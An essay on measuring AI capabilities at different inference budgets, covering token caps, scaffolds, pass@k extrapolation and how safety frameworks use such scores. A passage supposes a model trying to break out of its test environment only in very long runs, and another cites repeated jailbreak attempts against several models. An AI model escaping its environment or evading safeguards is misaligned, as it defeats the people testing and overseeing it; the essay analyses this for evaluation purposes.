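The number of tokens a model needs to reach a given score mainly measures efficiency. It misses a large part of the progress between generations, because new models also reach scores that older ones could not reach at any budget. Testing models under a small token cap has the same weakness, because the cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

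These are averages, and according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An evaluator who has found a dangerous capability in one model can't assume that its successor has it too, even if the successor's overall score is higher.

### How much progress is bought with inference

If each new model did better only because it cost more to run, progress would slow once that cost approached the cost of human labour. Redwood Research's distinction between larger tasks and more compute relative to human cost, described earlier, lets us ask how much of the progress comes from this extra spending.

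Redwood Research plots the time horizon a model reaches against the cost of running it. For a person, the plot is a straight line, because a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much. Redwood expects a model's curve to follow a similar line for short tasks, probably at a lower cost, and then level off as tasks get longer. A more capable model's curve follows the line up to longer tasks, so its total cost can be higher than its predecessor's while its cost relative to a human's stays the same.

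Suppose an older model can do one-hour tasks for $3 each, and a person charges $150 an hour, so the model costs 2% as much as the person. If a newer model does eight-hour tasks for $24 each, it still costs 2% as much, and developers could repeat this kind of progress many times. If those tasks cost $240 each instead, the model costs 20% as much as the person, and another tenfold rise in relative cost would make it twice as expensive.

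Redwood suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended partly on using much more compute relative to human cost. Redwood did not measure this, and it labels the data in its graphs as fake. A reader commenting on the post suggested a simple test: check whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

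AISI's frontier figures allow a rough calculation of relative cost, though at two budgets rather than for two generations of models. The horizon is 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million, so the cap rises from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens per hour of human work. By Redwood's definition, the longer horizon comes partly from larger tasks and partly from nearly three times as much compute relative to the human. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for reading, $8 per million tokens, using the full caps would cost $20 and $400. A person at $150 an hour would cost $300 and $2,100, so the model's cost rises from about 7% to 19% of the person's. Most attempts stop well before the cap, so the true percentages are probably lower.

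Setting budgets in proportion to human effort, as suggested earlier, would also let an evaluator separate gains due to higher spending from other gains. If every generation of models could spend 5% of what a person would cost on each task, any improvement would come from something other than a larger budget relative to that cost. Repeating the test at 50% would show how much more a user could get by spending more.

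### The scaffold's part in a comparison

Even at equal budgets, two scores may not be comparable if the models ran in different scaffolds. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to experiment to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans can solve all of the games.

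ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

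| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

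On the Standard harness, the best and worst effort levels are 45 points apart. On the Provider Adapter they are only 3 points apart, partly because the scores are too close to 100% to differ much. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work things out again from its notes, so it probably benefits more from extra thinking at each step.

Higher effort usually cost less in these tests, and on the Provider Adapter it cost less at every level. A model that understands a game sooner probably needs fewer moves, which would save more tokens than the extra thinking uses. Effort settings are therefore a poor substitute for budgets. To compare the harnesses at $15,000, an evaluator would need to know how far each run had got by the time it had cost that much, which this table does not show.

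ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of how well a model does with its maker's tools. Someone who builds a product on Astra can use those tools, so the Provider Adapter score may be closer to the performance they will get. But comparing one model's score on the Provider Adapter with another's on the Standard harness mixes the effect of the model with that of the scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how one such comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, spread after Astra's launch. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

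OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reports that Sol scored about three times as high when the scaffold kept its reasoning and compacted long conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. If the tripling held for the games behind the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%. Most of the gap to Astra's 99.9% would remain, so Astra was clearly better, but the published scores greatly exaggerated the ratio between the two models.

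ARC-AGI-3 also counts the player's moves, which don't depend on token prices or server speed. On the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. That baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level. By this measure, Astra learned the games with less trial and error than a typical successful player, but the count leaves out the computation it did between moves.

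Leaderboards have started to publish this kind of information. Artificial Analysis lists the cost per task next to its index. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, connects each model's results at different effort levels, and lists the harness used for each result. According to its notes, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but every Astra run in the table exceeds that limit. Enforcing the limit would remove the benchmark's highest scores from the chart.

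## Estimating performance at budgets too large to test

A state that wants one particular result, such as a way into one network, could spend $10 million on a single task. At Claude Fable 5.2's launch price, that buys 1.25 trillion input tokens, which is 25,000 times AISI's cap of 50 million. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at $10 million per attempt, would cost $3.55 billion. Nobody will run that test, so performance at that budget has to be estimated from cheaper runs.

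Noam Brown has proposed that evaluators openly estimate performance at untested budgets by projecting from runs at smaller budgets and stating how uncertain the projection is. AISI is developing methods to do this. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when the range of tasks a model can solve at all stops growing. Above such a budget, extra compute would mainly make the model more reliable on tasks it can already solve, and evaluators can estimate that improvement from repeated attempts. AISI still lists it as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict the results of high-budget ones.

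### Extending a straight line

On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so the simplest projection is a straight line in the logarithm of tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The slope is

(30 − 5) / log<sub>10</sub>(50/2) = 25 / 1.398 = 17.9 points per tenfold increase

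and the projection for 500 million tokens is 30 + 17.9, or about 48%.

A straight line like this cannot hold at every budget. It reaches 100% at about 410 billion tokens, gives 109% at the $10 million budget, and falls below zero under about 1 million tokens. As the model solves more of the benchmark, fewer unsolved tasks remain, so a larger budget has less room to raise the score.

Two measurements can't show where the bend begins. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points gives 66% at 500 million tokens, because it is still steep there. If the model has already reached its limit, the estimate is 30%. A power law, another pattern METR describes, gives an impossible 108%. Measurements at more budgets would rule out some of these curves, but McFadyen and colleagues note that existing studies rarely cover a wide enough range of compute.

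The projection also depends heavily on a few late successes. If the 5% and 30% come from 20 attempts, one had succeeded by 2 million tokens and six by 50 million. One more success between those budgets would raise the projection for 500 million tokens to 56%, and one fewer would lower it to 39%. Each success moves the projection by 8.6 points because it raises both the last measured score and the slope. With 355 attempts, one success would move it by only half a point.

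An evaluator can estimate this part of the uncertainty by drawing tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and fitting the line again. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the projection varies. This resampling doesn't test whether a straight line was the right choice, so the evaluator should also publish the projections from other plausible curves.

### Why average success rises slowly with repeated attempts

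Repeated independent attempts are easier to project than one long attempt, because the mathematics is simple. If a model solves a task with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which falls exponentially as k grows. The failure rate on a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its tasks. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is

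∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> dp = 1/(k + 1)

The model fails all nine attempts on a tenth of the tasks, so pass@9, the chance that at least one of nine attempts is right, is 90%. If the model instead has a 50% success rate on every task, pass@9 is 1 − 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or 99.8%. The table adds a third benchmark, where most tasks are either very easy or very hard for the model.

| Success rates of the tasks | pass@1 | pass@9 | pass@99 |
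|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Mostly near 0 or near 100% | 50% | 69% | 81% |

After k attempts, most unsolved tasks have a success rate below about 1/k. On the evenly spread benchmark, ten times as many attempts cuts the number of these tasks to about a tenth. The number falls more slowly when more tasks have success rates near zero. If the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup> near zero, the failure rate follows a power law, falling as k<sup>−b</sup>. The exponent b is 1 for the evenly spread benchmark and 0.2 for the third one, where ten times as many attempts removes only 37% of the failures.

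*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved this relation in both directions. Under mild assumptions, average success follows a power law only if the tasks' success rates have this kind of tail near zero. The paper uses the negative logarithm of the success rate, which almost equals the failure rate when failures are rare. Its data came from two earlier studies, one of small models attempting 128 mathematics problems and one of attackers using 159 prompts to extract harmful answers from several companies' models. Failure fell exponentially on each problem or prompt, while the averages mostly followed power laws.

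Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke its safeguards on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so no prompt had a success rate near zero, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

An average success rate that rises slowly with more attempts can mislead an evaluator about an attacker who needs to succeed at only one task. If the model has a 1% chance of success on that task per attempt, the attacker succeeds 63% of the time with 100 attempts and over 99% of the time with 500. The power law's exponent also depends on the tasks, so replacing some with harder ones may change the exponent measured for the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers find such neat patterns more interesting.

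### Predicting pass@k from a few samples

The usual way to predict pass@k is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the average success rate and the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated how success rates are distributed across tasks and calculated pass@k from that distribution. Because a very hard task and an impossible one can both show no successes in a small sample, the researchers fitted a distribution whose share of tasks with success rates below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, matched the observed share. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error was about a tenth of the straight line's.

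*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions on real data. The data covered contest mathematics, contest programming and harmful requests, with roughly 100 to 200 problems in each set and 10,000 samples per problem. The team predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from a small fraction of the samples and compared the predictions with the rates in the full data.

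The straight line did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' method did better, but its estimates were consistently too low for large k. The new method came closest by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem.

The new method also always draws its next sample from a problem with the fewest successes so far. Learning whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75% barely changes a prediction of pass@1,000, because success is almost certain at either rate, but learning whether it is 0.1% or 0.01% changes the prediction from 63% to 10%. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the benefit of this sampling rule from that of the better fit.

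Even the best of these methods assumes that every attempt at a problem is independent and has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from error messages or attackers who adapt to a model's refusals. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they point out that AI companies need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. The beta distribution also gives every task some chance of success, so the predicted share of tasks solved approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if half the tasks on a benchmark are impossible for the model and the true limit is 50%.

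Among published studies, Kazdan and colleagues' comes closest to making a forecast and later checking it at a high budget, although they already had the data when they made their predictions. No one seems to have done such a check for long agent runs. An evaluator could do one by fitting a curve to the results up to 5 million tokens, predicting the score at 50 million, and comparing it with the actual result. The error would give some idea of how far to trust the next tenfold projection.

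### Spending 11 times as much on open mathematics problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof checker Lean. Five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

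The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

| Conjecture | Attempts that resolved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
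| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These results allow a rough test of two projections from the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom divided $300 by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. At that rate, $220,000 would have paid for 22 solutions. Astra produced 14, and ten of those were repeated solutions to conjectures 74 and 126. The cost per conjecture resolved was about $44,000. Projecting from the average success rate fails here because solving the easiest problems again resolves no new conjectures.

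The second projection, the straight line, rises by 9.8 points per tenfold increase in spending, because Astra's two successes in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247, both in the second half of the budget. For 11 times the spending, it predicts a score of 13%, or about nine conjectures. If one of the two successful attempts had failed, it would have predicted four or five. The actual result was five, so a difference of one success in the benchmark run could account for the gap. The comparison is also not a fair test of the line, because the further attempts mixed longer runs with repeated ones and followed no fixed plan.

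Repeating the $300 attempt many times might not have found the other three solutions, since each cost more than $300. A pass@k prediction based on $300 attempts would also have missed them. They came from longer runs, and there is no theory for longer runs like the one for repeated sampling.

For most of the conjectures, the researchers had no successes to extrapolate from. They made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unresolved conjectures, between two and five at each, and all failed. If those conjectures all had the same success rate, the 95% upper bound on it would be 1.7% per attempt. The failures are consistent with that rate, at which 100 attempts per conjecture would resolve about 82% of them, and also with a rate of zero, at which even a million attempts would resolve none.

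According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI's list doesn't include costs for the outside solutions, so we can't tell from it whether Astra would have found them with more money.

### Work that produces nothing until late

Performance at large budgets is hardest to project when a task gives no sign of success until a lot of work is done. In *MirrorCode*, the test mentioned earlier that Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Many other programming benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task. A $10 cap would have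 ended the gotree attempt after 4% of that spending, almost certainly with a score of zero, and a projection from that score would have predicted zero at larger budgets too.

A more gradual measure might give earlier warning. MirrorCode's scaffold lets the model run some of the tests while it works, so an evaluator could record the share it passes at each budget. But the evaluator couldn't tell from that share how hard the remaining tests will be. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test, so gotree remains unsolved even though its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001, which Epoch AI treats as nearly perfect. The failed test involved a rarely used command for editing dates. The models may also have seen the original programs in training, which could make them more likely to succeed at a given budget than they would be on new work.

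The original MirrorCode study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on most tasks, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. One run in the original study lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Even so, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. The $10 million budget is more than 3,800 times the cost of that run, so an evaluator with the same resources would have to project across more than three tenfold increases in spending.

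Some behaviour may appear only in runs of this length. If a model tries to break out of its test environment only after 100 million tokens of failed work, an evaluator who makes runs of 1 million tokens will never see it happen, however many runs they make. If the model instead tries about once per billion tokens, regardless of run length, 355 of these runs give the evaluator a 30% chance of seeing it. Long runs also depend on repeated summaries of earlier work, and a mistake in one summary can affect everything that follows.

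### Models that know their budget

AISI's method takes the scores at all smaller budgets from one long run, which is valid only if the model would have worked the same way with those budgets. METR points out that this holds if each step depends only on what has already happened, not on what the model expects to happen next. Someone with a week to solve a problem may spend the first day reading, but would have to start at once if they had only a day. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell an agent its budget and how they will score it, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

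Extrapolation could give an estimate that is too high or too low. If a model expects 50 million tokens and spends the first 5 million on preparation, its score at 5 million will be lower than if it had known it had only 5 million. The measured curve is then too steep, and a line through it will overestimate performance at larger budgets. But a model that knows it has 500 million tokens might choose a plan that would make no sense at 50 million, and score above the line.

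Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Timely Machine* that existing models adjust poorly to a time limit. They measured how long models normally took to answer questions, then gave the models three quarters of that time and a tool for checking the clock. GPT-5.1 finished on time on 33% of AIME mathematics problems and 34% of MATH problems, and used the tool on only 8% of the MATH problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the tool every time but finished only 33% of the AIME problems on time.

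Training improved how often models finished on time. Ma and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model finished 53% of the AIME problems within the time limit, compared with 30% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which is the same size. These were short questions with time limits, so the results may not apply to agents with token budgets. If they do, estimating performance at several budgets from one long run may be fairly accurate for models that ignore their limits, but become less accurate as developers train models to plan around them.

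A test can easily give a model the wrong information about its budget, as happened in the FrontierMath Erdős run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and excluded a $405 solution from the benchmark score, but they acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if it had been given its true budget. An evaluator can measure the effect of telling a model its limit by doing so in separate runs at two or three budgets, then comparing those scores with the ones read from a single long run.

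## Using the result in a release decision

A capability curve has a score for every budget, but a developer deciding on a release must decide whether the model has reached a threshold. Companies set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. The policies mostly don't specify which budget's score to compare with the threshold.

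### What the frameworks require of a test

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. Its testers therefore use "the highest-capability tier of system settings", the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The framework gives no token budget, number of attempts or spending limit, so a tester could follow it, choose the highest reasoning effort, and still stop each attempt at 1 million tokens.

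A low cap can also end the inquiry early. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results with the other evidence. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability level and recommend no further action. If it has doubts, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts, but a low cap gives it less reason to do so by holding scores down.

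Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't mention test-time compute. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy is more specific about money. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with "millions of dollars available" and help from recent PhDs. One way for models to reach the threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, "within a factor of 5".

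That last phrase implies a large token budget. If a model may cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces, and an expert costs $150 an hour, testers could spend $750 per hour of human work. At Claude Fable 5.2's launch price, that buys 94 million input tokens. By the earlier calculation, AISI's cap of 50 million tokens allows about 3.6 million per hour of human work. A test that matched the wording of Anthropic's threshold would need a cap about 26 times as high.

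Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this rule with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met the new requirement, whereas they can check whether it used a set percentage of compute, even if it used that compute badly.

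Ord reports that European law goes further and obliges developers to account for inference compute, through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details what the EU AI Act requires of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate policy for models covered by the Act.

In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that companies update their frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use" and plot models' performance against compute when evaluating them. His criticism fits Anthropic's current policy well. It fits OpenAI's only in part, since the best settings and scaffolds usually use a lot of compute. Google's framework at least varies the attacker's resources with the type of harm, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a compute budget. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes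 the broader criticism that OpenAI's document "does not discuss details of the capability evals".

### Why elicitation matters more near a threshold

Developers could once get by with weak elicitation because their models were far below the thresholds. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or asking the model to write out its reasoning, but it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low (Anthropic, 2026). A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

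Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 relied on the same kind of margin. It allowed Anthropic to release a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, the margin for AI research had shrunk. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

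The budget matters most when a developer reports that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. Testing with a larger budget could overturn the self-improvement finding, but it could not show that the models are less capable in the other two areas than OpenAI found.

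Readers often can't tell what budget an evaluation used, as with Google's tests of Deep Think mode. AISI says some organisations now report their limits, but not consistently.

### A model that reaches the threshold only at a large budget

Suppose a developer has set an indicative threshold of 20% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and its model is the one in AISI's hypothetical case, which scores 5% at 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% at 50 million. On the straight line drawn earlier through those two points, the score reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. Reading that many tokens costs about $110 at Fable 5.2's launch price, before any discount for text the model rereads.

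| Intended use of the score | Score to use | Against the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer gets from a product that stops at 2 million tokens | 5% | not relevant |
| Comparison with another model | both scores, next to the other model's at the same budgets | not relevant |
| Misuse by someone who can spend about $110 per task | about 20% | at the threshold |
| Misuse by a well-funded group | at least 30% | above |
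| Publishing the model's weights so that anyone can run it | at least 30%, measured again after fine-tuning | above |

For a decision about misuse, the developer should treat the threshold as reached. The 5% figure is accurate for a customer whose product stops early, but an attacker who can afford $110 can continue past that point.

An attacker using 2 million tokens per attempt might still solve more than 5% of the tasks by trying repeatedly. Twenty-five attempts would use the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt. The score would rise to 72% if every task were equally hard for the model, but stay at 5% if the model always solved the same tasks. A threshold of 20% is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the number of attempts.

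The size of the test matters too. With 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 25% for the lower score and 12 to 54% for the higher one. Both intervals include 20%, so neither score could show whether the model's true success rate is above or below 20%. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the interval around a score of 30% is 25 to 35% if all attempts are independent. If the model instead solves a given task either every time or never, the repeats add no information and the interval is about 19 to 41%.

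Now suppose another model scores 15% at 50 million tokens. It is below the threshold, but the evaluator can calculate how much larger a budget would take it across:

m = (T − s) / g

Here T is the threshold, s is the score at the largest budget tested, g is the same growth rate as in the plateau test, and m is the number of tenfold budget increases needed to reach the threshold. This model is 5 points below the 20% threshold. If its score is rising by 17.9 points per tenfold increase, as the first model's did, m is 0.28 and it would reach the threshold at about 95 million tokens, less than twice the tested budget. If its score is rising by only 1 point, m is 5 and it would need 100,000 times the tested budget. The formula assumes that the straight line continues, so it is more useful for spotting a thin margin than for proving a wide one.

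Reaching a threshold doesn't always prevent a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can release a model at the High level once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text it will halt further development until it has specified them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitors that read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response, and planned tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations.

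A developer that wrongly treats the threshold as reached pays for unnecessary safeguards, and some of its customers get refusals they shouldn't. Wrongly treating the threshold as not reached can be much worse, because the developer may release a model without protection against what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a reason to use the higher score when the evidence is unclear.

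### What a reader needs to check the decision

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. A reader who wants to check the decision above needs somewhat more information. The entries in this table are invented.

| What to disclose | Example | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20%, set before testing | whether the developer moved it after seeing the score |
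| Model and settings | release version with refusals removed, highest effort | whether refusals or a low setting reduced the score |
| Limits | 50 million tokens read and written, no limit on turns, 48 hours | whether another limit ended attempts before the token cap |
| Scaffold | command line, summaries of long records | whether an attacker could use a better one |
| Size of the test | 71 tasks, five attempts each | how uncertain the score is |
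| Feedback and selection | the target reveals success; no answer key | whether an attacker would have the same information |
| Scores at several budgets | 5%, 20% and 30% at 2, 14 and 50 million tokens | whether the score was still rising |
| How attempts ended | 30% succeeded, 42% ran out of tokens, 28% repeated themselves | how far a larger budget could raise the score |
| Cost | average and highest cost per attempt | who could afford to do the same |

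A reader can use the row on how attempts ended to work out that an unlimited budget, with the same scaffold and stopping rules, would give a score between 30% and 72%. They can use the cost to judge whether the budget fits the attacker the developer had in mind.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision, but may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. A company might have good reason to withhold its scaffold or its tasks, but publishing its token cap would give an attacker almost no help in building a weapon or breaking into a network.

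Outside reviewers could check test-time compute budgets that a company doesn't want to publish. Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review of its Risk Reports, which are its periodic assessments of the dangers of its models. However, it requires a review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A finding that a model is below that threshold therefore doesn't automatically get a review, though it is the finding most likely to be wrong because the testers used too small a budget.

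### Rules triggered by training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act imposes additional duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and also considers the company's revenue. Regulators can apply such rules without first testing every model.

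Ord argues that inference scaling weakens these rules. A developer could train a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below either limit, and a user could then give it 10,000 times more inference compute to make it perform like a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. That would be far too expensive for every query, but someone might do it for a few important tasks. He acknowledges that performance often reaches a plateau however much compute is added, though he expects companies to keep finding ways to raise it. He doesn't want to abandon the thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of training compute.

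Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this argument in August 2026. The institute's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it matters whether more inference could make up for less training. He grouped published results on four benchmarks by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains.

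To reach 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million, which is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. His own figures therefore imply that making up for less training takes somewhat fewer extra tokens at inference than he says, which slightly weakens his reply to Ord.

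With the corrected figure, Ord and Ruiloba Portilla also differ little on the exchange rate. Ord's example replaces three orders of magnitude of training with four of inference, or 10,000 times more. At 1.2 orders of inference for each order of training, the same replacement would take about 3,000 times more inference, and at 1.4 it would take about 16,000 times more, so Ord's figure falls within that range. They disagree about whether the exchange can continue that far, and Ruiloba Portilla's data covers only one tenfold step.

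His token budgets are also small. The counts are totals for a whole run of the 198-question benchmark, so the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100, or fewer if each run repeated the questions. AISI's cybersecurity tests allow thousands of times more. A plateau in short answers to science questions is weak evidence of how an agent will perform when it can run code and test an exploit for days.

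Models with more training also tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day, isolates this effect better. The larger model had about nine times more training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. He found that the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. If that holds generally, inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute on the tasks most relevant to danger. But he estimated each gain from only two effort settings and compared only one pair of models.

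He did not study repeated sampling, which he lists as future work. It may be the best use of compute for an attacker who can check each attempt against a real target. He also writes that regulators should allow for the possible jump in capability when they set training thresholds.

A training threshold can therefore still help a regulator choose which models to examine first, but it can't show that a model below it is safe. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of inference, though he admits this would make a simple rule less clear-cut. Another option is to regulate models by their measured capabilities, assuming a large inference budget. He thinks the EU's existing Act would allow this but California's SB 53 would not. Such a rule would make the choice of evaluation budget a legal question as well as a technical one.

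A developer can also get around the thresholds by using a lot of inference compute to produce good answers, then training a new model to give similar answers with much less. DeepMind used this method repeatedly to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose final version played at a professional level even without search. Ord notes that this compute would count as training under the EU Act, but oversight would begin only when the company put the model on the European market. Ruiloba Portilla accepts that this second argument remains a challenge, although he found only circumstantial evidence that language-model developers are using the method. If they are, a model's score at a very high inference budget may be an early sign of how its successor will perform at a low one.

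### The case against very large budgets

Large budgets make testing slow and expensive. At Fable 5.2's launch price, running a single set of tasks with 355 attempts of 50 million tokens each would cost $142,000, before any discount for reread text. AISI warns that the test environment must also stay stable throughout a long run. Companies also release models often. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

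The results may also describe a situation that rarely arises, since most customers will never spend $400 on one question. The post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that high inference costs limit who can misuse a model, since a terrorist group that stole one would struggle to pay for much output. A commenter on the post argues that search raises a score quickly but the gains then level off, so further progress needs a better model. AISI cautions that its findings come from cybersecurity and may not apply in other fields.

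Evaluators can make the cost easier to accept by reserving large budgets for tests that could change the decision. They can give every task a small budget, then raise it where the score is rising and close to the threshold. In the worked example, the evaluator could run all 355 attempts in parallel and stop once 71 had succeeded, because the final score would then be at least 20%. The run would reach that point at about 14 million tokens per attempt and cost at most $39,000. To report that a model has not reached the threshold, the evaluator still has to run the unsuccessful attempts to the full budget, and a developer who wants to make that claim can reasonably be expected to pay for those runs.

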